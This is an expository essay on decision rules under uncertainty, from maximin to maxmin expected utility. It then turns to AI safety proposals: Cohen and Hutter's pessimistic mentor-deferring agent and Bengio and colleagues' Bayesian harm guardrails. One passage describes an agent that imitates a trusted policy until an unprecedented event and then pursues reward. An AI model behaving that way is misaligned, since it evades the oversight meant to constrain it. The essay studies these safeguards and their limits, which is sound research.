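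The statistician Herman Chernoff considered this kind of reversal a serious defect because he thought an undesirable option should not affect the choice among the others. A new option can justify a different choice if it changes what the agent believes about the directory. If only computers that hold shared work have an alert function, then discovering the function is evidence that the directory is shared, and a sensible agent becomes more cautious. But an agent using minimax regret switches from moving to leaving even if it has always known that every computer has the function, in which case the function is not evidence that the directory is shared.

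Comparing the actions two at a time, with regret computed only within each pair, is an obvious repair, but it can produce a cycle when there are three worlds. Suppose the utilities in the three worlds are $(10,5,1)$ for action A, $(0,10,4)$ for B and $(5,2,10)$ for C. Between A and B, A's largest regret is 5 and B's is 10, so A wins. B beats C because their largest regrets are 6 and 8, and C beats A because theirs are 5 and 9. Each action loses to another, so the agent has no best choice.

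Chernoff also doubted that differences in utility measure regret. Getting 3 when one could have had 5 may be less regrettable than getting 9 when one could have had 11.

The alert also exposes a problem with Hurwicz's rule. At $\alpha=0.9$, moving scores 4.9 and the alert scores 6.2, so the agent sends the alert. The alert gets its 8 points only if the directory is shared, and the rule ignores how likely that is. An agent that averages with $p=0.1$ also scores moving at 4.9 but scores the alert at −8.2.

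### Rules for a set of priors

Most agents know something about the odds without knowing them exactly. Suppose the agent's evidence restricts $p$ to values between 0.01 and 0.20. It can compute the expected utility of each action under every distribution in this set $C$, and judge the action by the lowest result:

$$\max_{a}\,\min_{P\in C}\,\sum_{w}P(w)\,u(a,w)$$

This rule is *maxmin expected utility*. Gilboa and Schmeidler gave the rule its best-known foundation in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, a 1986 working paper that became a journal article in 1989. Each action's expected utility is linear in $p$, so its minimum is at one end of the range. Here that is the upper end, because a higher $p$ makes deleting and moving worse.

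| Values of $p$ in the set | Delete | Move | Leave | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 only | 6.7 | 5.67 | 0 | Delete |
| 0.01 to 0.20 | −12 | 3.8 | 0 | Move |
| 0 to 0.25 | −17.5 | 3.25 | 0 | Move |
| 0 to 1 | −100 | −5 | 0 | Leave |

A single distribution gives ordinary expected utility, and the set of all distributions gives maximin. Evidence from 100 earlier directories supported the range from 0 to 0.25, so even a modest sample stops this agent from acting like a maximin agent. But evidence about the lower end of the range doesn't affect the choice. The agent behaves as if $p$ were certainly 0.20, whether the range starts at 0.01 or 0.19.

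That would change if an action did better at high $p$. The alert's expected utility is $18p-10$, which is lowest at $p=0.01$. The agent would then judge moving as if 20% of such directories were shared and the alert as if 1% were, and compare the two results.

Gilboa and Schmeidler derive the rule from conditions on preferences, as Savage did for expected utility. They keep his demand for a complete and transitive ranking, add a continuity condition, and require that an action whose result is at least as good in every world be at least as good overall. Two further conditions do most of the work:

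- *Certainty-independence.* If the agent prefers $f$ to $g$, it also prefers a lottery between $f$ and some fixed result to the same lottery between $g$ and that result. The standard independence condition requires this even when the third option's result varies from world to world.
- *Uncertainty aversion.* If $f$ and $g$ are equally good, a mixture of them is at least as good as either.

An uncertainty-averse agent can value hedging. In Ellsberg's example, an urn holds red and black balls in unknown proportions. Tossing a fair coin to decide which color to bet on wins with probability 1/2 whatever the urn contains, so an agent may reasonably prefer this to either bet alone. The standard independence condition rules out that preference.

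Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that preferences satisfy all these conditions exactly when the agent ranks actions by their lowest expected utility over some closed, convex set of distributions. "Convex" means that averaging two members of the set always gives another member. The set is unique unless the agent is indifferent among all actions. The rule yields the common choices in Ellsberg's three-color urn, because an agent who follows it values each bet with an unknown chance of winning by the lowest chance in the possible range.

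Like Savage's probabilities, this set is derived from the agent's choices. A wide set may mean that the agent has little evidence, or that it is very cautious about the evidence it has, and the theorem alone doesn't show which. Gilboa and Schmeidler also discuss reading the set as the distributions that are possible in a statistical problem, in which case their conditions support Wald's rule. They quote Wald's view that a minimax solution seems reasonable when a prior distribution doesn't exist or is unknown to the experimenter.

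Isaac Levi, who defended unnamed probabilities in the dispute over precise beliefs, asked less of the agent. He called an action *E-admissible* if it maximizes expected utility under at least one distribution in the set:

$$\exists P\in C\ \text{such that}\ \sum_w P(w)\,u(a,w)\ \ge\ \sum_w P(w)\,u(a',w)\ \text{ for every } a'$$

For $p$ between 0.01 and 0.20, deleting is best up to $p = 4/99$ and moving is best above that, so both are E-admissible. Leaving is never best in this range, so the agent must not choose it, however cautious leaving seems. E-admissibility does not decide between deleting and moving, but Levi allowed a further test among the remaining actions, such as comparing their worst outcomes, which would favor moving.

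E-admissibility and maxmin expected utility can conflict. Suppose someone can bet on red from the unknown urn, bet on black, or take a ticket that wins the same prize with a known probability of 49%. If they consider every mixture possible, the lowest chance of winning either bet is 0, so maxmin expected utility selects the ticket. But whatever the urn contains, at least one color has a 50% or higher chance of winning, so the ticket is never the best option and is not E-admissible. The conflict disappears if the person can toss a fair coin to choose between red and black, because this guarantees a 50% chance of winning.

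### Milnor's conditions

The mathematician John Milnor compared four rules that use no probabilities from evidence by testing them against ten conditions. His *Games Against Nature* (1951), a RAND memorandum that appeared in a book in 1954, covers maximin, Hurwicz's rule, minimax regret and the *Laplace rule*, which gives every world the same probability and maximizes expected utility.

All four rules satisfy six of these. They rank all actions completely and transitively, don't depend on how one labels the actions or worlds, and always favor an action that is better in every world. They are also continuous and unaffected by a change in the scale of utility, and adding an action that is no better than an existing one in any world doesn't change how they rank the others. The rules differ on the other four conditions:

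| Condition | Laplace | Maximin | Hurwicz | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding any new action leaves the ranking of the old ones unchanged | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Adding the same amount to every action's utility in one world changes nothing | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Splitting a world into two identical copies changes nothing | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A coin toss between two equally good actions is no worse than either | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

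The examples of the employer's payment of 7 points and the alert have already shown two of these failures. The Laplace rule's failure appeared earlier, when equal weights were given to a list with "shared" split in two. Hurwicz's rule fails the coin-toss condition for any $\alpha$ above 0. For example, at $\alpha=3/4$ the actions $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$ both score 3/4, but a coin toss between them has expected utilities of $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,0)$ and scores 3/8.

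No other rule could satisfy all ten conditions either. Milnor proved that the Laplace rule is the only one that ranks actions completely, ignores labels, favors an action that is better in every world, and satisfies the first two conditions in the table. Any rule that meets all ten would therefore have to be the Laplace rule, which fails the third condition in the table. The table shows which conditions each rule fails.

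For a long time critics cited the Laplace rule's sensitivity to splitting as a reason to reject it. Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, replies that every plausible rule has the same problem, so the argument would be a reason to reject them all. His proof begins with two actions, $(2,1)$ and $(1,2)$, which are equally good if the agent has no information about the two worlds. Splitting the second world in two turns them into $(2,1,1)$ and $(1,2,2)$. If splitting doesn't matter, they are still equally good. A third action, $(2,2,1)$, has the same utilities as $(1,2,2)$ in a different order, so those two are equally good, and by transitivity $(2,2,1)$ is as good as $(2,1,1)$. But $(2,2,1)$ is better in the middle world and no worse elsewhere, so it should be the better action.

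Gustafsson's argument uses a stronger dominance condition than Milnor's, since it requires a strict preference even when an action is better in only some worlds and no worse in the rest. Maximin, Hurwicz's rule and minimax regret all violate this condition, and minimax regret also depends on which actions are on the menu. Someone could keep maximin and use dominance to break ties, but that adds a separate principle to the rule. Gustafsson's conclusion is uncomfortable because he doesn't claim to know how to divide up the worlds. He considers treating two worlds as distinct whenever some possible action would have different outcomes in them, but concedes that this would probably produce an enormous number of worlds.

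### Harsanyi's objection to maximin

The economist John Harsanyi criticized maximin in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), a critique of the political philosopher John Rawls. In his example, you live in New York and have two job offers. One is a tedious, badly paid job in New York, and the other is an interesting, well-paid job in Chicago that requires you to fly there at once. Because the worst outcome of accepting the Chicago job is dying in a plane crash, maximin requires you to take the New York job, however unlikely a crash is. Harsanyi added that someone who took the rule seriously could never cross a street.

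One possible reply is that a sensible person leaves plane crashes out of the table, just as Savage allowed people to drop worlds they regard as virtually impossible. Maximin then favors the Chicago job, but the person needs probabilities again, because she has to decide how improbable a world must be before she may ignore it. That decision does more to determine her action than maximin does.

Rawls used maximin to argue for principles of justice that people would choose without knowing what place in society they will have. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he limited maximin as a rule for choice to situations with three features: the person has reason to distrust any estimate of the probabilities, cares little about gains above what maximin guarantees, and could hardly accept the worst outcomes of the alternatives. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* (1974), he wrote that he didn't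 intend the criterion for small-scale choices, such as how a doctor should treat patients.

The job offers lack at least two of these features, since we have good records of plane crashes and most people would care a great deal about the better job. So Harsanyi's example refutes maximin as a general rule but not Rawls's restricted version. Harsanyi, however, found it implausible that a basic moral principle should apply to large matters and not to small ones.

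The second and third features also weaken the case for a separate rule. If the agent really cares little about clearing the directory and could hardly accept destroying other people's work, its utilities should reflect this, perhaps with +0.1 for deleting a temporary directory and −10,000 for deleting a shared one. An agent that averages these utilities would then leave the files at any $p$ above about 0.00001 if deleting were the only alternative. Only the first feature gives the agent a reason not to average, because it concerns the probabilities themselves.

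### The objection to ambiguity aversion

Harsanyi's example does not count against Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, because a set of priors can limit the probability of a crash to one in a million. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) raise a different objection in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*. They argue that anyone who accepts the common choices in Ellsberg's experiment as rational must also accept behavior that most economists would call absurd, such as caring about irrelevant sunk costs and refusing free information.

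The urn of three colors shows how someone could refuse free information. A person who uses maxmin expected utility prefers a bet on "black or yellow", with its known chance of 2/3, to a bet on "red or yellow". Before she bets, someone offers to tell her whether the ball is yellow. If it is, she wins either way. If it isn't, the chance of red is between 1/3 and 1 and the chance of black is between 0 and 2/3, so she will bet on red. Accepting the information therefore amounts to betting on "red or yellow", for which her lowest chance of winning is only 1/3, so by her own standard she does better to refuse it and bet on "black or yellow".

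In *Two out of three ain't bad*, a reply to Al-Najjar and Weinstein, Siniscalchi argues that the bettor doesn't dislike information. If she could commit in advance to betting on black, hearing about yellow would do her no harm. She refuses the information to avoid a later choice that she disapproves of now. Siniscalchi considers this a rational trade between information and commitment. If she thinks over the whole pattern and isn't embarrassed by it, he sees no standard of rationality that requires her to be.

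This explains why she refuses, but refusing still has a downside. Suppose an agent could find out whether a directory is shared without using any time or resources, but declined because it expected to change its mind afterwards. That explanation would be of little use to the files' owners, who would want the agent to check, or its designer to let it commit to a plan before checking.

In *Rejoinder* (2009), Al-Najjar and Weinstein credit Gilboa, Schmeidler and others with exposing important weaknesses in the foundations of economics. They also concede that the Bayesian method doesn't explain what makes a belief reasonable.

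### Conditions for using a worst-case rule

The strongest reason to plan for the worst case is an adversary who can bring it about. Suppose an attacker learns that the agent deletes any directory labelled "temporary", and starts putting that label on shared ones. The record in which 3% of such directories were shared is now useless, because the attacker chooses the state of the world after studying the agent's policy. In a *zero-sum game*, where one player's gain is the other's loss, each player has good reason to choose the strategy with the best guaranteed result, since the opponent will look for any weakness. When the state of the world is merely unknown, there is no opponent to exploit weaknesses, so the same caution needs another justification. An intermediate case is an attacker who can relabel enough directories to raise the shared proportion to 20% but no further. Applying maxmin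 expected utility over that range lets the agent use what it knows and still guard against him.

A lack of usable probabilities can be that other justification, for instance on the agent's first day on an unfamiliar computer. But complete ignorance is rare and often brief. A record of 100 past directories was enough to make "move" the cautious choice, so an agent that could get such a record but kept using maximin would give up about 5 points per directory at $p=0.1$.

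Even with an adversary, or with no probabilities, a worst-case rule works well only if some action has a tolerable worst outcome. So far that action has been leaving the files, which has a utility of 0 in both worlds. Now suppose a third world in which a faulty program is filling the directory. Unless someone deletes the contents, the disk will be full by morning and the computer will fail. Moving the files to a folder on the same disk doesn't help.

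| Action | Temporary | Shared | Filling | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | +10 | −100 | +10 | −100 |
| Move | +6 | −5 | −101 | −101 |
| Leave | 0 | 0 | −101 | −101 |

A maximin agent now deletes the files, because −100 is better than −101. It does so even if "shared" has a probability of 0.1 and "filling" has a probability of one in a million, which gives deleting an expected utility of −1 and moving about 4.9. If the computer's failure were worth −99 instead, the agent would be indifferent between moving and leaving. With the failure at −101, minimax regret also leads the agent to delete, because the largest regret is 100 for deleting and 111 for the other two actions.

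Real tables often look like this one, because almost any action leads to disaster in some imaginable world. The choice then depends on small differences between imagined disasters, which are usually the least reliable numbers in the table. Maxmin expected utility does better if the agent can bound the probabilities. If the probability of "shared" is between 0.01 and 0.20 and that of "filling" is at most 0.001, the lowest expected utilities are −12 for deleting, about 3.7 for moving and −0.1 for leaving, so the agent moves the files. But the agent needs evidence for the 0.001 bound. If it has none and allows any probability for both "filling" and "shared", it goes back to deleting.

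## The pessimistic Bayesian agent

A maximin agent deletes everyone's files if its list of possible worlds includes one where a faulty program might do slightly more damage than deletion, even if the odds of that world are one in a million. An agent with a prior can avoid this by ignoring the least probable worlds before it looks for the worst case. Cohen and Hutter (2020) define such an agent in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* and prove theorems about its safety and performance.

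The agent is an idealized reinforcement learner, a program that learns from experience how to collect reward. At each step it takes an action, then receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Here a world is a *world-model* $\nu$, which gives the probability of each observation and reward after any history and next action. The agent starts with a prior weight $w(\nu)$ for every world-model on a list $\mathcal M$ and uses Bayes' rule to update it to a posterior weight $w(\nu\mid h_{<t})$, where $h_{<t}$ is everything that happened before step $t$. The list may be infinite if its members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on.

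The value of a policy $\pi$ in world-model $\nu$ is its expected reward from now on, with later rewards counting for less:

$$V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t})=(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb E^{\pi}_{\nu}\Big[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma^{k-t}r_k\,\Big|\,h_{<t}\Big]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is at least 0 and less than 1, and multiplying by $1-\gamma$ keeps the value between 0 and 1.

### Choosing an action or deferring

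At each step the agent ranks the world-models by posterior weight and adds them to a set, heaviest first, until their total weight exceeds a number $\beta$. The members of this set, $\mathcal M_t^\beta$, are its *retained worlds*. It then looks for the policy that does best in the worst of them:

$$\pi^\beta=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\nu\in\mathcal M_t^\beta}V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t})$$

An agent with $\beta=0.95$ is "95% pessimistic". Its *coverage* is the probability that the true world is among the retained ones, and under the agent's own posterior this probability is above 0.95.

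Like maxmin expected utility, this rule scores each policy by its lowest expected result over a set, but here the posterior determines the set, so the set changes as evidence arrives. If "temporary" has a weight of 0.9, "shared" has almost all the rest and the faulty program has one millionth, an agent with $\beta=0.95$ keeps the first two worlds, drops the third and leaves the files alone. With $\beta$ close to 0, it would keep only the most probable world and act as if that world were certain.

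Pessimism discourages exploration. If a retained world predicts disaster from an action that nobody has tried, the agent won't try it, and so never finds out whether the prediction was right. Cohen and Hutter therefore add a mentor, who may be a person or a policy that the designers already trust. The agent doesn't know the mentor's policy, so it keeps a second posterior over possible mentor policies and updates it whenever the mentor acts. At each step it does the following:

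1. It draws one world-model and one mentor policy at random from its two posteriors, and calculates the value $X_t$ of following that policy in that world-model.
2. It calculates its own pessimistic value, $Y_t=\max_\pi\min_{\nu\in\mathcal M_t^\beta}V^\pi_\nu$.
3. It draws a positive random number $Z_t$, for instance uniformly between 0 and 2.
4. It defers to the mentor if $X_t>Y_t+Z_t$ or if $Y_t=0$. Otherwise it follows $\pi^\beta$.

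If the pessimistic value is 0.5 and the mentor's sampled value is 0.9, the agent defers when $Z_t$ is below 0.4, which happens with probability 0.2. The condition $Y_t=0$ covers the case where every policy has value zero in at least one retained world.

### Matching the mentor

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's. If $\mu$ is the true world and $\pi^m$ the mentor's policy, then with probability 1

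$$\liminf_{t\to\infty}\;\big[V^{\pi^\beta}_{\mu}(h_{<t})-V^{\pi^m}_{\mu}(h_{<t})\big]\ge 0$$

They also prove that the probability of deferring, $\theta_t$, approaches 0.

Both results rest on a lemma about the retained worlds. If the true world has a positive prior weight, all the retained worlds eventually predict the results of the policy in use accurately, because any world-model either comes to make the same predictions as the true one or loses its weight. If the mentor's policy kept looking better than the pessimistic one by a fixed margin, the agent would keep deferring with some steady probability and observing what happens. Its retained worlds would then come to predict the results of the mentor's policy one step ahead, then two, and so on. Any advantage the mentor still had would have to lie further and further in the future, where discounting makes it negligible, so the margin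 can't last.

Neither theorem gives a time by which its result must hold. A deferral probability of $1/t$ would approach 0, but the agent would never stop asking. Cohen and Hutter know of no finite performance bounds for environments as general as theirs. Bounds on total regret are impossible in these environments because a single irreversible mistake can reduce every later reward.

The agent can also outperform its mentor. In one of their examples, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between "heads", which earns 1, and "tails", which earns 1/2. Whatever $\beta$ is, the agent chooses heads more than half the time in the long run, so raising $\beta$ doesn't turn it into a copy of its mentor. Someone recording the agent's choices will eventually become 99% sure that they don't come from a fair coin.

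### Respecting precedent

The main safety theorem is about events that have never happened before. An event $E$ is a set of histories that end in an action, for instance all those in which the agent has just deleted a directory after seeing another user's file in it. With probability at least

$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}$$

the agent never causes $E$ for the first time at any point in its life. If $E$ does happen, the mentor chose the action that first brought it about.

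To prove this, Cohen and Hutter construct a world-model $\mu_E$ that is identical to the true world $\mu$ until $E$ happens and gives zero reward forever afterwards. The constant $c_E$ is the ratio of the prior weight of $\mu_E$ to that of $\mu$. As long as $E$ hasn't happened, the two make identical predictions, so no evidence can change this ratio. The posterior weight of $\mu$ is also unlikely to fall far. The chance that it ever drops to a tenth of its prior weight is at most one in ten, and the same holds for any other fraction. So $\mu_E$ probably keeps a weight above some small positive number. If that number is larger than $1-\beta$, the agent can't reach a total weight of $\beta$ without including $\mu_E$, and any policy that would immediately cause $E$ has a pessimistic value of zero. The agent then chooses another policy, or defers if every policy has a pessimistic value of zero.

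The required $\beta$ depends on $c_E\,w(\mu)$, which is the prior weight of $\mu_E$. If the true world has a prior weight of 0.01 and $\mu_E$ has a hundredth of that, a 95% guarantee requires $\beta$ to be at least 0.999995. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor choose the first actions, so that evidence raises the weight of the true world before the agent takes over. If that weight rises to 0.5 and $\mu_E$ still has a hundredth of it, $\beta=0.99975$ is enough.

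Nobody has to define $E$ for the agent. Cohen's plain-language account, *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (michaelcohen, 2020), gives the example "Everyone is probably about to be dead". Cohen also says the theorem can cover delayed harm, because an action that will eventually cause a disaster with at least some probability $p$ counts as an event. But recognizing such an action may take more computation than the theorem allows.

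The protection also ends once the event has happened. If the mentor carelessly deletes one directory with another user's file in it, the theorem no longer rules out the agent doing the same. But it does follow that as $\beta$ approaches 1, the agent probably never takes an action that the mentor would never take, provided the agent's world-models can recognize such actions.

The ratio can't change before the event, which helps a pessimist but can harm an agent that averages. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) studies agents that pursue reward under a limit on how far they may depart from a Bayesian imitation of a trusted policy. The imitation averages over many models of that policy, and some of them predict completely different behavior after an event that has never occurred. When such an event first happens, no evidence has counted against those models, so the imitation still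 gives some probability to behavior that the trusted policy would never show. The limit is therefore weak in new situations. An agent could imitate the trusted policy until something unprecedented happens and then start to pursue reward.

### What the theorems assume

The first assumption, realizability, is that the true world is in $\mathcal M$ and the mentor's policy is on the agent's list of mentor policies. Cohen and Hutter point out that $\mathcal M$ can include every world-model that a computer program could approximate, which would make the assumption harmless. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning with sets of distributions, is designed to work without the assumption.

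The precedent theorem also requires $\mu_E$ to be on the list. Cohen and Hutter ensure this by including every world-model that runs within certain time and memory limits, and by assuming that checking for $E$ at each step stays within those limits. The designers therefore need an upper limit on how hard the bad event is to recognize. According to michaelcohen, a more complex event requires a higher $\beta$.

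A smaller assumption is that the agent's actual rewards always stay above some positive number. This ensures that the pessimistic value is zero only finitely often. Without this assumption, the safety results would still hold, but the performance results would not.

Finally, the agent needs unlimited computation. Cohen and Hutter describe an algorithm that approximates its choices by examining every possible sequence of actions, observations and rewards up to some horizon. With two possible actions, two observations, two rewards, a discount factor of 0.99 and a tolerance of 0.01, the horizon is 459 steps and there are more than $10^{414}$ sequences. Cohen suggests in his post that an adversary could approximate the worst case by searching for a simple world-model that fits past observations but predicts a bad outcome for the agent's plan. The theorems are not guaranteed to hold for such an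 approximation.

### A cut-off that ignores the stakes

In the directory case, the agent drops "shared" whenever $p$ is below $1-\beta$. At $p=0.03$ with $\beta=0.95$, "temporary" has a weight of 0.97, which is enough on its own, so the agent deletes the files. With $\beta=0.98$, it must also consider "shared", so it leaves the files alone because that has the best worst case.

| $p$ | $\beta=0.95$ | $\beta=0.98$ | Expected utility |
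|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Delete | Delete | Delete |
| 0.03 | Delete | Leave | Delete |
| 0.045 | Delete | Leave | Move |
| 0.1 | Leave | Leave | Move |

At $p=0.045$, the 95% pessimistic agent takes more risk than one that averages. Deleting has an expected utility of 5.05 and moving has 5.505, so an averaging agent moves the files. The pessimistic agent deletes them because it has removed the only world in which deletion does harm. It does not move the files at any value of $p$ or $\beta$. When it retains one world, the best action is either to delete or to leave, and when it retains both, leaving has the best worst case.

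A larger harm wouldn't change the agent's decision. If destroying a shared directory had a utility of −1,000,000, deletion at $p=0.03$ would have an expected utility of about −30,000, but the agent would still drop "shared" at $\beta=0.95$ and delete.

The mentor doesn't help here either. If we treat the job as a single step and rescale the utilities so that −100 becomes 0 and +10 becomes 1, an agent that retains only "temporary" has a pessimistic value of 1. No mentor can exceed that, so the agent never asks. With $\beta=0.98$, the pessimistic value is about 0.91, the value of leaving the directory alone. If the agent knows that its mentor deletes temporary directories and leaves shared ones, and $Z_t$ is uniform between 0 and 2, it then defers about 4% of the time.

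This is consistent with the precedent theorem, which requires $1-\beta$ to be smaller than the weight of the world that matters. But the designers have to decide how small a weight could matter, which requires knowing how bad the harm could be. Conformal prediction, a statistical method for building sets that contain the true answer at a guaranteed rate, offers another way to choose which worlds to retain, but a high coverage rate alone doesn't account for the stakes either.

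### Bounds on the probability of harm

An agent could instead consider both how probable a world is and how likely harm is in that world. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, use this idea to build *guardrails*, which are checks that reject an action when its estimated probability of harm is above a limit $C$. Some other process proposes the actions. The designers would like to know the probability of harm in the true world, but that world is hidden, so they look for an upper bound on this probability that the agent can calculate.

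They illustrate the problem with a committee whose members hold different theories, all equally compatible with the data. One member is right, but nobody knows which, so a vote could go wrong if that member is in the minority. Using the committee's highest estimate of harm can't understate the danger, but if some theories are less plausible than others, it gives too much influence to the least plausible ones.

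Their first bound uses the theory $\tilde\tau$ for which posterior probability times probability of harm is greatest:

$$\tilde\tau\in\arg\max_\tau\;P(\tau\mid D)\,P(H=1\mid x,\tau,D)$$

Here $D$ is the data, $x$ is the situation and proposed action, and $H=1$ means that harm occurs. If the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, then after some finite number of them the probability of harm under the true theory $\tau^*$ never exceeds the probability under $\tilde\tau$. This is because, with enough data, the true theory has the highest posterior, so $\tilde\tau$ can be chosen over it only if it gives harm at least as high a probability. The theorem doesn't give the number of observations required.

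Suppose harm means that someone loses their work, and that deletion causes this with probability 1 in a shared directory and 0.001 in a temporary one. At $p=0.03$ the products are 0.03 for "shared" and 0.00097 for "temporary", so the cautious theory is "shared", the estimate of harm is 1, and the guardrail rejects deletion. "Temporary" has the larger product only when $p$ is below about 0.001, and the estimate then falls to 0.001. If moving the files never destroys anyone's work, the guardrail allows it, and an agent that averages over the remaining options moves them, which the pessimistic agent would never do. But the size of the loss still has no effect beyond the definition of harm, since losing one file and losing a thousand both count as $H=1$.

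Data that an agent collects by acting are rarely independent, because each choice affects what it sees next. For this case, Bengio and colleagues use the result that the posterior of the truth rarely falls far below its prior. They rank the theories by posterior probability and keep a theory if its probability is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. If $P(\tau^*)$ is the prior probability of the true theory and $\alpha<\delta P(\tau^*)$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, at every step and for every action,

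$$P(H=1\mid x,\tau^*,D)\;\le\;\max_{\tau\ \text{kept}}P(H=1\mid x,\tau,D)$$

A weaker bound, which doesn't require building this set, is the largest product of posterior and harm probability, divided by $\delta P(\tau^*)$. With $\delta=0.05$ and $P(\tau^*)=0.1$, the divisor is 0.005, so any product above 0.005 gives a bound greater than 1, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1.

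The stronger bound also depends on how finely we divide the worlds. At $p=0.1$ and $\alpha=0.05$, the guardrail keeps "shared". If we split "shared" into ten worlds of probability 0.01, one for each possible owner, none of them reaches 5% of the combined probability, and the guardrail drops all ten. Cohen and Hutter's set can't lose this much, because the worlds it drops always have a combined weight below $1-\beta$. The theorem still holds, since each of the ten worlds has a smaller prior and so requires a smaller $\alpha$. But the designers don't know which world is true, so they have to guess how small its prior might be.

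All these bounds require the true theory to have a positive prior probability. Without that, the agent's beliefs may never settle. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, a coin is fair, but the agent gives positive probability only to two biased coins. If the biased coins land heads 60% and 40% of the time, the odds between them are $1.5^k$, where $k$ is how far heads is ahead of tails. A lead of 10 for heads gives odds of about 58 to 1 for the first coin, and the same lead for tails gives those odds for the second. The lead swings back and forth indefinitely, so the agent becomes nearly certain of one false theory, then of the other. With $\beta=0.95$, it would repeatedly retain only one of the two.

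### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a *bandit*, a standard problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among several actions, or arms, with unknown average rewards. Each of the ten arms has a known list of ten features, each 0 or 1. A hidden list of ten more zeros and ones determines which features add to an arm's average reward, so there are 1,024 possible worlds, all with equal prior probability. Rewards vary randomly around each arm's average. If a reward exceeds a threshold, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. The threshold is roughly the average reward one would expect from the best arm, so pursuing reward conflicts with staying safe. An episode lasts at most 25 steps and ends early if the guardrail rejects every arm.

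The experiments ran 10,000 episodes for each setting and compared guardrails based on the two main bounds with two others. One averages the probability of harm over the posterior, and the other cheats by using the true world. The cheating guardrail had almost no explosions when the limit $C$ was small enough. At $C=0.1$ it had many, which is unsurprising, because 25 actions that each have a 10% chance of exploding give about a 93% chance of at least one explosion. The averaging guardrail had no explosions at small limits and frequent ones at larger limits, and it generally earned less than the cheating one.

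The performance of the guardrail based on the stronger bound depended almost entirely on $\alpha$. When $\alpha$ was close to 1, the guardrail rarely rejected an arm and explosions were frequent. When $\alpha$ was close to 0, it rejected nearly everything, so the agent was safe but earned little. At intermediate values, it performed much like the averaging guardrail, sometimes with more explosions and less reward and sometimes the reverse. The guardrail based on the first bound was about as conservative as the stronger one at low $\alpha$, although the first bound assumes independent data and the data here were not independent.

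The theorem guarantees that the estimate of harm is high enough with probability at least $1-\alpha/P(\tau^*)$. If the true world has a prior of 1/1,024, a 95% guarantee requires $\alpha$ to be below about 0.00005, and an $\alpha$ above 1/1,024 gives no guarantee. In the experiment, the estimates were high enough much more often than the theorem guarantees, but the good overall rate came from the less dangerous arms. For arms with a true 50% chance of exploding, a large $\alpha$ usually produced an estimate that was too low. The experiment was also easier than most real problems, because the true world was always on the list and there were few enough worlds to check them all.

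### From the worst theory back to the average

Bengio and others returned to averaging in later proposals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that estimates the probability of harm by averaging over all plausible hypotheses. If two explanations fit the data equally well and only one predicts harm, the system should not pick one arbitrarily. It can reject an action that is dangerous under only some interpretations of a safety rule, if those interpretations are plausible enough. With the same probabilities of harm as before, the average probability of harm from deletion at $p=0.03$ is about 0.031, so a guardrail with a limit of 0.01 would reject deletion without searching for a cautious theory.

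Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) develop this proposal further in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Their guardrail compares the predicted odds of harm if the system gives an answer with the odds if it withholds one, and withholds the answer if the difference in log-odds reaches a threshold. This assumes that withholding is the conservative choice, and they say that cases where abstaining is itself risky need separate analysis. They also assume that the whole sequence of answers is safe, because answers that each pass the test could still add up to a serious risk over time.

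Unlike the 2024 bounds, the 2026 paper's theorem limits the probability that training produces a predictor whose guarded use would raise the risk of harm too far. The limit is the product of two numbers: the largest share of dangerous predictors among those with similar errors before training, and the factor by which training could increase that share. Bengio and colleagues argue that both should be small but concede that neither can be computed directly in practice. They also measure harm by the ideal Bayesian posterior rather than by the true state of the world, so if the data and the prior give too little weight to a hazard, a predictor that matches the posterior perfectly will underestimate it.

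### Safe enough to be useful

Cohen, writing as michaelcohen, said it wasn't clear to him how useful his agent would be if it were cautious enough for people to be confident that it was safe. A more pessimistic agent would need more observations before it started acting, and he thought it would be less likely to outperform people, although he hadn't tried to prove this.

Rohin Shah, who reviewed the work for the Alignment Newsletter, commented under the post that such an agent might end up always deferring to the mentor. He thought it valuable to show that pessimism gives an agent some good properties. But he doubted that any method that ignores what people value could rule out every catastrophe and still be useful enough to replace other techniques.

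Taken literally, "always" conflicts with the theorem that deferral fades away for any fixed $\beta$ below 1. But the theorem doesn't limit how long this takes, and it can take a long time. For example, an agent might give a prior probability of 0.99 to a world in which deleting temporary directories is harmless, and divide the other 0.01 among worlds in which the first, second, third or some later deletion ends all reward, with the $n$-th such world getting $0.01/(n(n+1))$. Each harmless deletion by the mentor rules out one of these worlds. With $\beta=0.95$ the agent is willing to delete immediately, and with $\beta=0.999$ it needs to see 10 harmless deletions. With $\beta=0.999995$, the value from the earlier safety calculation, it needs to see 2,020. If it is equally suspicious of other kinds of action, it will need separate demonstrations for each.

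Cohen and Hutter are more hopeful about moderate levels of pessimism. They hesitantly suggest that people "very often" fail to notice and exploit patterns that are 99% likely to be real, given what they have seen. A 99% pessimistic agent could use those patterns and so outperform its mentor. But at $\beta=0.99$ the precedent theorem may guarantee nothing. Even if the mentor's early actions have raised the weight of $\mu_E$ to 0.005, the lower bound on the probability of safe behavior is $1-0.01/0.005$, or −1.

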